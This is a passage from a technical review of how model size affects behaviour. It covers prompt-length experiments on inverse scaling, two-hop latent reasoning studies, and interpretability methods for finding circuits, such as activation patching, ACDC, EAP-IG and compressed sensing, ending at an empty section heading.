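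Hakim proposes that large models write too much and that the extra text introduces errors. On the selected problems, the large models' answers averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for the small models. To test this explanation, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three prompts. The control prompt was the original, the brief prompt asked for a short answer, such as a solution in under 50 words, and the direct prompt asked for only the answer.

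| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Small models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 |
| Direct | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 |

The brief prompt cut the lead by two thirds, almost entirely because the large models improved. The direct prompt cut it further, but about 15 of those 36 points came from the small models getting worse. Someone looking only at the size of the lead would miss this difference.

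The results also varied by benchmark.

| Benchmark | Selected problems | Small models' lead, control | Small models' lead, brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and technology exams) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |

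On the last two, the large models overtook the small ones. Hakim takes this as proof that the large models had the ability all along, but the two reversals are based on only 24 problems.

#### What else the prompts changed

BoolQ was the exception, but there was little reason to expect the gap to shrink there, because the brief prompt asked for slightly more text than the control. The control prompt already told models to answer only "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt asked for a yes or no and a reason, in up to ten words. This is a simpler explanation than Hakim's suggestion that understanding a passage requires a longer answer.

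On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the control prompt gave no instructions about the form of the answer, while the brief prompt asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation. Hakim's scoring program marked an answer wrong if it found no letter, so the brief prompt may have helped partly by telling models how to reply. The ARC-Easy result makes this plausible, because a lead of 71.4 points means that the large models scored at most 28.6% on those science questions, which is close to guessing. The study also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, so a model that reached the limit might never have stated its conclusion.

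Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen answers by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But a random sample would include only about 15 answers to the 115 selected problems, where any errors in scoring large models' answers would be concentrated.

#### Selecting problems by their trend

Hakim chose the problems because small models did better on them, which creates the same bias that affected Saxena and colleagues' cases. Suppose a small model gets 70% of all questions right and a large model gets 80%, and the wording of the prompt determines at random which questions each one misses. The small model will be right and the large one wrong on 14% of questions (0.7 × 0.2). The small model leads by 100 percentage points on those questions, but with any new wording it will get 70% of them right and the large model will get 80%. The trend reverses even though the new wording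 has no particular effect on either model.

Real mistakes are less random than this, so the bias would be smaller. But Hakim's control condition can't reveal the bias, because the models always chose the most probable next token. Repeating the original prompt should therefore have reproduced the answers that Hakim used to select the problems. Only the brief and direct prompts produced new answers.

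The small models' scores suggest that selection is not the whole explanation. Hakim had selected problems on which the small models did well, so their scores should also have dropped under a new prompt, but the brief prompt lowered them by only 3.1 points. However, the brief prompt shortened the small models' answers by only 15%, compared with 60% for the large models, so it may have changed fewer of the small models' answers.

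A fairer test would select the problems with one prompt and measure the original gap with a reworded prompt that allows answers of the same length. It would keep the format instructions the same in every condition. It would also try the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems, because large models might lose as much there as they gained on the selected ones.

The choice of models matters too. Two of the four "large" models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, were below the study's own threshold. The larger of these two, from DeepSeek, is listed as a base model, while all the small models had been further trained to follow instructions. Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction an upper bound, because the large models in this experiment were especially prone to writing too much.

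#### What happens inside the models

Even a fair version of this experiment would leave several internal explanations possible. Each extra sentence might add a small risk of error, or a model might represent the right answer early and lose it as the text grows longer. Hakim suggests that large models learned to write at length because human raters reward thorough answers, but says the experiment does not establish why these models need a limit. The brief prompt changed the output, but nobody measured what changed in the model's layers.

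### Splitting a behaviour into steps

Many tasks require a model to do one thing and then use the result to do another. Leaving aside lucky guesses,

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{first step}) \times P(\text{second step} \mid \text{first step})$$

Suppose that as models grow, success at the first step of a two-step task rises from 50% to 90%, while success at the second stays at 40%. The overall score rises from 20% to 36%. It can't exceed 40% until the second step improves, but someone who saw only the overall score might expect a larger model to pass 50%.

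In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) measured two such steps separately. They used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which a model has to complete without writing out any reasoning. The first step, or *hop*, is to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, whom they call the *bridge entity* because he connects the two facts. The second hop is to retrieve his mother's name, Lula. They tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts of 52 types.

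#### The first hop

To measure the first hop, Yang and colleagues took the residual-stream vector $x^l$ that layer $l$ produces at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". They then applied the model's own final step to this vector, which converts it into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The *entity recall score* is the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name:

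$$\text{EntRec}(x^l) = \log\,\text{softmax}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(x^l)\,W_U\big)_{\text{first token of ``Stevie Wonder''}}$$

$W_U$ is the language-model head, and LayerNorm is the normalisation just before it. A higher score means the layer's output points more strongly towards Stevie Wonder.

The first hop counts as a success if this score is higher for the original prompt than for a similar prompt that describes someone else. In one version of the test, the researchers changed the song, for example to "Thriller". In the other, they kept the song and changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second version is a useful check because the title alone might raise the score for Stevie Wonder, whatever the rest of the phrase says. Either version would succeed half the time by chance.

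#### The second hop

The *consistency score* compares the model's predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If $p_2$ and $p_1$ are the two sets of next-token probabilities, then

$$\text{Cnst} = -\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2,p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1,p_2)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when one distribution gives little probability to the tokens that the other favours. Yang and colleagues preferred this to accuracy because a model may have the wrong name for the mother. If it gives the same wrong name to both prompts, it may still have made the second hop.

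They then tested whether stronger recall of Stevie Wonder makes the two sets of predictions more alike. They moved $x^l$ slightly in the direction that raises the entity recall score fastest:

$$\hat{x}^l(\alpha) = x^l + \alpha\,\nabla\,\text{EntRec}(x^l)$$

The second hop counts as a success if the consistency score starts to rise as $\alpha$ increases from zero. By the chain rule, its rate of change at that point is

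$$\frac{d\,\text{Cnst}}{d\alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha=0} = \nabla\,\text{Cnst}\cdot\nabla\,\text{EntRec}$$

so the test asks whether the directions that increase the two scores are less than 90 degrees apart. Unrelated directions pass half the time, and a network with random weights did pass at about that rate. The test records only whether the consistency score rises, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one.

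#### Different trends for the two hops

The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the layer where that share was highest. The last two columns show how many of the 52 prompt types had a share above 0.8.

| LLaMA-2 model | First hop, song changed | First hop, relation changed | Second hop | Types above 0.8, first hop (song changed) | Types above 0.8, second hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
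| 7B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 18 | 10 |
| 13B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 25 | 7 |
| 70B | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 34 | 5 |

The first hop became more reliable with size, especially between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the second did not. With so many prompts, random variation among them is unlikely to explain the small fall to 0.61. But there is only one model at each size, so the fall may be specific to the 70-billion-parameter model.

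A single score for the whole task would have hidden the difference between the two hops. Multiplying the first-hop score (with the song changed) by the second-hop score gives 0.45, 0.47 and 0.48 for the three models, because the gain in the first hop nearly cancels the loss in the second. When Yang and colleagues counted prompts that passed both tests at the same layer, the share for the 7-billion-parameter model was 0.46, against 0.25 by chance, and it did not increase with size. When the relation was changed instead, the share rose only from 0.38 to 0.43. These combined figures suggest that size makes little difference to how the models process such prompts, although the first hop had clearly improved.

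How often LLaMA-2 makes the second hop also depends heavily on the kind of fact, which averaging over prompt types hides. For prompts that ask for the president of the country with a given national anthem, the second hop passed at least 82% of the time in all three models.

#### Why the measured effects may be too small

Yang and colleagues say their results might be a lower bound on the models' ability to connect two facts. Their test covers a single route, which starts from one layer's output at one token and depends on the first token of a name. It would miss information spread over several layers or tokens, or an answer retrieved in some other way. If larger models rely more on other routes, their second hop could be improving while the measured share stays flat.

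Some prompts pass by chance, so the pass rate isn't a strict lower bound on the share that use the route. If prompts that don't use the route pass half the time, a pass rate of $f$ means that a share of $2f-1$ use it. By this estimate, the second hop uses the route in 28% of prompts at 7 billion parameters and 22% at 70 billion. In the smallest model, the first-hop score when the song is changed also peaks at the last layer. There is no later layer to use that output, so this recall of Stevie Wonder comes too late to help with the second hop.

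### Newer tests of two-hop questions

A model can sometimes answer a two-hop question correctly without connecting two facts. If a biography in its training data mentions both "Superstition" and Stevie Wonder's mother, the model may have learned to associate the song directly with her. Later researchers have therefore tried to exclude questions with such shortcuts.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built questions from chains of facts in Wikidata, a public database. They removed any chain in which the database directly linked two non-adjacent entities, or in which one entity's name contained the name of a later entity. For each model, they kept only the chains whose individual facts it knew. With written reasoning turned off, the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

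The same models got every two-hop question right when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 other chains. They knew all the facts in the first test and could follow the questions in the second, so the low scores weren't caused by missing knowledge or confusing wording. The models seem to have trouble retrieving a second fact from memory when they haven't written down the first answer. But putting the facts in the prompt isn't always enough. Given a random network of 50 to 60 points, these models could almost always name a neighbour of a point, but could name a point exactly two steps away only 9 to 40% of the time.

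How a model learned the facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which rules out shortcuts from earlier training. The models could not combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

#### Commercial models

The most capable models have improved at combining facts without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7% of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. On three-hop questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the individual facts right, but did worse than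 Opus 4 on questions that combined them.

These results don't contradict the flat second hop in LLaMA-2, because Greenblatt measured whether models answered correctly, while Yang and colleagues measured one internal route to the answer. They make it harder to argue that the second hop is beyond models of this general kind. But they can't show what caused the improvement, because the developers have not published the models' sizes and the models differ in many other ways. Computation at the time of the answer also mattered. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave the models more tokens to process but no new information, raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60% without changing its parameters.

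The Gemini figures are less certain than the others, because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt supplied the start of the answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

#### Models trained for comparison

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, makes a more controlled comparison using 64 base models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on the same collection of text. The two-hop prompt gives the birth years of three people, then states that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them. The model must give the birth year of one of the second three, and guessing among the three years scores 33.3%. A one-hop version states five people's birth years and asks for one of them.

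Models of every size scored close to 100% on the one-hop version. On the two-hop version, the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and all the other models stayed within 5 points of guessing. If a model follows the link with probability $t$ and otherwise guesses, its accuracy is $t + (1-t)/3$, so a score of about 50% means that it follows the link only about a quarter of the time. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text, although the transformers still scored at least 99.5% on the one-hop version. Since the models could find a single statement, they must have failed at connecting two.

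This split is convincing partly because every model took both tests under the same conditions. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, found a similar pattern in three models that extracted 82 to 92% of the relevant details but solved only 20 to 80% of the problems. They tested each model on 15 problems and used models from different families, so their result provides little evidence about the effect of model size.

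### Why the second hop may lag behind

Splitting the behaviour into steps narrows the search for a mechanism, because an explanation must account for why the second hop fails when the first succeeds and the model knows both facts. Experiments on small transformers suggest some possible mechanisms.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on some two-hop questions that combined them. The model learned to answer new questions if their second fact had been the second hop of a training question, but its accuracy stayed near chance if that fact had appeared in training only on its own.

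The researchers' explanation is that the network finds a single fact mostly in its lower layers. By layer 5 it already represents the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into output. In a two-hop question, layer 5 represents the bridge entity instead, and the upper layers have to look up a second fact, which they never learned to do for facts the network saw only in isolation during training. When the researchers trained the upper layers on those facts, using internal vectors as input, the network did substantially better on the questions it had failed. Making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four also helped, because the network could then use the same lookup twice.

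This would explain why LLaMA-2's first hop improved with size while its second did not, but nobody has shown that LLaMA-2 stores facts this way. The training objective may also matter. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed a network that passes the bridge entity back through its own layers. Two of its three versions answered new two-hop questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, the network improved and then got worse. The decline came from the second hop, even though the network could still recall both facts.

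Some of the difficulty of multi-hop questions may come from the amount of data and the number of layers they require. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops. In their larger data set, three-hop questions required ten times as many training examples as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions a hundred times as many. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops. When the first two relations in a four-hop question were always the same, the original amount of data was enough, so the need for more data came mainly from the number of possible combinations.

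The second hop did not get stronger with depth in LLaMA-2, whose models range from 32 to 80 layers. But all three models trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the larger ones had no more examples of combined facts to learn from. If the second hop depends mainly on such examples, it could stay equally strong across these three models and still improve in models trained on more or different data.

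## Finding the components responsible within one model

Splitting a task into steps shows which step a model fails at, but not which attention heads and MLP layers carry out each step. To find them, researchers change internal values while the model is running and measure how its answer changes. The standard example is completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store ..." with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task *indirect object identification*. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small does it. The model has 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

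### The contrasting prompt and the score

The procedure starts with a second prompt that differs from the first only in the feature under study. Changing the second "John" to "Sally" keeps the grammar the same but removes the repetition, so the model gives John and Mary roughly equal probability. Any part of the model that contributes to this change in probabilities must respond, directly or indirectly, to the repeated name.

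The choice of prompt limits what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component won't show up if it responds the same way to both prompts. With the "Sally" prompt, for example, the experiment misses any head that only recognises that the next word should be a name. They recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring what each component does, and wide changes, such as replacing all the names, for confirming that a finished circuit has no missing parts.

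Next comes a score. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a *logit*. The *logit difference* is

$$\text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name. It preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the same model an accuracy of only 79.7%, probably because it requires the correct name to beat every other token and not just the other name.

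Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits roughly add up too. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead if the corrupted prompt makes the model favour the wrong name. Any change that damages the model in general will then make it less sure of that name, which looks like an improvement. Checking the two logits separately will reveal this.

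### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

*Activation patching* replaces a component's output with its output from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the basic experiment as using two prompts and three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence. The researcher saves every component's output and records the logit difference.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher does the same with the "Sally" sentence.
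3. In the patched run, the model processes one of the two sentences again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the value saved from the other sentence.

Researchers then repeat the third run for each component. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and that it falls to 2.1 when one head in the clean run is given its value from the corrupted run. That head's effect is 1.4, or 40% of the gap between the two runs. Researchers can then rank the heads by their average effect over many sentences.

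### Necessity and sufficiency

*Noising* puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the component's information is necessary for the right answer. *Denoising* puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that information is sufficient to restore the right answer. The two tests can give different results, for example when a later component combines the outputs of two heads.

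| How the later component uses A and B | Corrupt A alone in the clean run | Restore A alone in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both | The answer is lost | No effect |
| Either one is enough | No effect | The answer returns |

A researcher who used only one of these tests would miss both heads in one of the two cases.

Denoising also tends to find only a cross-section of the circuit, because a late component's clean output already contains the results of earlier steps. Restoring that output can bring back "Mary" while every earlier component stays corrupted.

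*Ablation* tests whether a component is necessary, and it doesn't need a contrasting prompt for each sentence. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a reference set. Later components may never normally receive a zero, so zero ablation can make them fail for reasons unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which removed the information about who was who but kept the grammar.

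### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

Patching a head changes everything that depends on it, including later heads. Wang and colleagues developed *path patching* to find out which components affect each other directly. It replaces a head's output only where a chosen target receives it. They started at the logits and worked backwards through the model.

Three heads in the later layers had a large direct effect in favour of the correct name. They attended mostly to "Mary", and Wang and colleagues suspected that the heads copied whatever name they attended to. To check, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They called these heads *name movers*.

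The researchers then looked for heads that influence where the name movers attend, and found four in the middle layers. When they corrupted the input from these four, the name movers attended more to the first "John". So in the normal run, these *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

Heads one step earlier detect the repetition. Some attend from the second "John" directly to the first. Others are induction heads, but here the S-inhibition heads use their output mainly as a signal of where the first "John" was, not as a prediction of the next word. The whole procedure is to find the repeated name, stop attending to it, and copy the other one.

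The finished circuit has 26 heads, including two kinds that complicate the search. Two heads consistently lower the score of the correct name, perhaps to prevent overconfident predictions. Others are backups that take over when the name movers are disabled. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, so testing them only by removal would have made them look almost irrelevant.

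The circuit also excludes the MLP layers. Disabling most of them one at a time did little harm, but the model could not do the task when all those after the first layer were disabled together. The 26 heads account for how information moves between words, but not for everything GPT-2 small needs to produce "Mary".

### How much performance the circuit keeps

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measure how much of the model's performance a circuit keeps when everything outside it is disrupted:

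$$f = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $b$ is the full model's score on clean prompts, $b'$ is its score on corrupted prompts, and $m$ is the score on clean prompts when every connection outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. A faithfulness $f$ of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run.

Wang and colleagues' circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, against 3.56 for the full model. If the corrupted prompts leave the two names equally likely, $b'$ is 0 and faithfulness is 3.10/3.56, or 87%. If the corrupted prompts instead made John the correct answer, so that $b'$ was −3.56, the same logit difference of 3.10 would give a faithfulness of 6.66/7.12, or 94%, and a circuit with no preference between the names would have a faithfulness of 50%. Faithfulness figures are therefore comparable between models only if the researchers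 corrupted the prompts in the same way.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues tested for *completeness* by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and comparing their scores. The scores stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class of heads. But an automated search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit doesn't behave like the full model under every removal. They also tested for *minimality*, which means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads, and found that every head contributed at least 1% of the original score in some condition.

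#### Choosing the size of the circuit

There is no natural point at which to stop removing components. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits that contain 1 to 2% of the connections and recover at least 85% of performance. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, avoids a single cut-off by measuring faithfulness at several sizes. If $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit, its two summary scores are

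$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR and CMD differ in how they treat components that harm performance. Leaving out GPT-2's two negative heads, for example, can push $f$ above 1. This raises CPR, for which higher is better, but it also raises CMD, for which 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests CPR for finding components that make a model succeed, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm, including unwanted behaviour. CMD is therefore the natural choice for studying inverse scaling, where the harmful components may be the ones of interest. However, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that correctly ranks harmful components as important will include them early, which lowers $f$ in small circuits and worsens the method's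 CMD score.

### Automating the search

GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and larger models have many more. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts at the output and works backwards, giving each connection its corrupted value in turn. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

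For prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model has to supply a later year, ACDC kept 68 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It was worse at finding components that hurt performance. On the indirect object task, it missed the negative heads when it used the logit difference as its measure, and with other measures it found them only at very low thresholds. The results depended heavily on the threshold, the measure and the corrupted prompts. Repeated searches can return different circuits that work equally well.

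#### Estimating effects from gradients

*Edge attribution patching* estimates the effect of every connection at once. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v L$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the input to $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide all these values.

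The estimate fails when the loss is flat near the clean value but not further away. Suppose the loss is $\max(0, 1-z)$, the clean value of $z$ is 2 and the corrupted value is 0. Corrupting $z$ raises the loss from 0 to 1, but the gradient at the clean value is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

Hanna and colleagues' version, EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. If $z$ changes evenly between them, its values at five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradient is −1 at the first two points and zero at the rest, so the average is −0.4. Multiplying this by the change in $z$, −2, gives an estimate of 0.8, close to the true effect of 1.

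On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as those from the plain gradient method. The difference was large for subject-verb agreement, where the plain method's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. On the indirect object task, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits, measured by logit difference, levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on actual patching quickly passed 0.8.

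Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* that attribution patching drops the S-inhibition heads when producing a very small circuit. They used attribution patching only to narrow the search, then applied a slower method that learns which connections to keep. This preserved the S-inhibition heads and was 46% faster than the baseline algorithms. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching's estimates.

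Researchers can also use smaller units than heads and MLP layers. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), connect learned features, which are often easier to interpret than whole components. But researchers must train a set of features for each model before drawing any graph, and a feature in one model may have no obvious counterpart in another.

#### Removing random groups of heads

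All the patching methods need contrasting prompts and usually a short answer to score. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, need only a test with a score. They set the outputs of a random group of heads to zero, measure the model's accuracy, and repeat this with other groups. They then fit

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j + \varepsilon_i$$

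where $y_i$ is the accuracy in trial $i$, $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with every head in place, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was removed and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the effect of removing that head. The error term $\varepsilon_i$ absorbs any interactions between heads.

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so 100 trials leave far more unknowns than measurements. The method handles this by assuming that only a few heads matter and penalising solutions with many non-zero effects. Under ideal conditions, the number of trials needed to find $k$ important heads among $N$ grows roughly as $k\log(N/k)$. For five important heads, going from 512 heads to 1,920 increases the number of trials by less than 30%, whereas the number needed to test every head separately almost quadruples.

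In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues used 100 trials to find five attention heads whose removal lowered the score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by 40.6 percentage points. The average score on four general tests fell by only 1 point. Two of the heads accounted for most of the GSM8K drop, and an earlier study had linked those two to reading the numbers in an arithmetic problem. This agreement is good evidence that the method finds heads with a real function.

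The method doesn't find a circuit, though. When Bair and colleagues kept only the important heads and removed most of the others, the model did poorly, so the heads were necessary but not sufficient. The list of heads is also unreliable. With 100 trials, the search recovered on average half of the top two heads found by testing each head individually, and a third of the top five. With 300 trials, it recovered two thirds of the top two and about half of the top five.

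A lower score on one task after a head is removed also doesn't show that the head is specific to that task. Removing one early head from the same model lowered its scores on almost everything, and made the model repeat sentences or write the same program whatever the question. Bair and colleagues excluded such heads from their lists.

They also report that capabilities are more concentrated in larger models, but their mathematics results are mixed.

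| Model | Heads | Fall in GSM8K score after removing five heads (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 40.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 512 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1,920 | 23.3 |

The fall is not consistently greater in larger models. A weak model also has fewer points to lose, so percentage-point falls are a poor way to compare models with different starting scores.

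In the two smallest Llama models, removing a single attention head reduced scores to chance on both MMLU and a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, while scores on the other general tests held up. Bair and colleagues found no such head in the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller models may rely on a shared mechanism for answering multiple-choice questions, whatever the subject.

### Choosing a method for many model sizes

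| Method | What it measures | Runs needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Effect of removing a component | One per component | Can push later components outside their normal range |
| Activation patching | Total effect of the information that differs between two prompts | One per component, plus two | Backup components can hide an effect |
| Path patching | Effect along one connection | One per connection | Too many connections in large models |
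| ACDC | Which connections the model can do without | About one per connection | Depends on the threshold and the measure |
| EAP-IG | Estimated effect of every connection | About five forward and backward runs | Estimates can be wrong |
| Attribution graphs | Effects between learned features | Features must first be trained for each model | Features are hard to match between models |
| Compressed sensing | Effect of each head on a test score | 100 to 200 runs of the whole test | Finds some critical heads but no circuit |

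EAP-IG is the best starting point for studying a behaviour with contrasting prompts and a short answer across many model sizes, because the number of runs it needs doesn't grow with the number of components. It also had the best average result on the MIB benchmark, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. But its result on the indirect object task was weak enough to justify patching the highest-ranked components directly in every model. The prompts, type of corruption and range of circuit sizes should be the same for every model. ACDC is practical for small models, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used it on all five of their Pythia models.

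Some behaviours don't fit this design. To find out whether a model gives real references, for example, researchers need an outside program to check a long answer, so they can't measure the effect of a patch with a single logit difference. Compressed sensing can still identify heads that the behaviour depends on, and researchers can then study those heads with narrower prompts.

### Early studies of large models

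In 2022 and 2023, two groups applied these methods to models hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters, 4,608 attention heads and 64 MLP layers. They tested it on 14 tasks with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt.

To rank the MLP layers, the researchers removed each one separately and measured the change in accuracy. There were too many attention heads to test this way, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients. They then removed components in steps of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. They could remove only about 20% of the MLP layers without losing accuracy when the prompt had no examples, and 10% when it had some. Removing 70%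 of the heads and 20% of the MLP layers together lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points when the prompt had no examples.

Effects on individual tasks were sometimes much larger than the averages. On the two most variable tasks, removing a single MLP layer could raise or lower accuracy by up to 20 points. On two tasks, accuracy without examples rose after 70% of the heads were removed.

Largely the same heads mattered for different tasks. Bansal and colleagues removed heads according to their average importance on the 14 tasks, then tested the model on tasks outside that set. On MathQA, a mathematics test, accuracy stayed within 1 or 2 points of the result from a ranking made specifically for MathQA. The average ranking worked less well on LAMBADA, a word-prediction task. Induction heads were common among the important heads, but many unimportant heads could also copy tokens, so copying ability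 alone doesn't identify the heads a task needs.

This study measured which components OPT-66B could do without, which differs from measuring which ones it normally uses. For example, GPT-2's name mover heads normally contribute most to its performance on the indirect object task, yet removing them reduces that performance only a little. Bansal and colleagues also did not try to explain how the remaining 30% of the heads perform the tasks.

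#### Multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) attempts such an explanation for Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads, by studying how it picks the letter of the correct answer in MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter model of the same family scored 26% when it had to choose a letter, which is about chance, but 32% when scored on the text of the answers. Chinchilla scored 68% and 65% respectively. The smaller model therefore had some of the knowledge but could not match an answer to its letter. Lieberum and colleagues think only the larger model has this ability because multiple-choice questions are rare in training data, not because the step is hard for a network to learn.

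They first calculated how much each component directly raised the logit of the correct letter. Forty-five components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP layers) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one question into the model's run on another recovered most of its performance on the first question. Since this is a sufficiency test on components near the output, it doesn't establish how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct.

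The most informative components were the *correct letter heads*, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. Other heads supply them with information from the text of the correct answer. To learn how a correct letter head selects the right letter, Lieberum and colleagues examined the vectors whose comparison determines where it attends. They could reduce these vectors to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. They hypothesised that the three dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "third", rather than its letter, such as "C".

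They tested this by changing the labels. Changing the punctuation made little difference, as expected if the heads used a general list-position feature. But with random capital letters in place of A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did the task badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore represent position in a list to some extent, mixed with something specific to the usual letters. Explaining the heads was harder than finding them, which had been fairly straightforward even at 70 billion parameters.

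#### Models studied in 2025 and 2026

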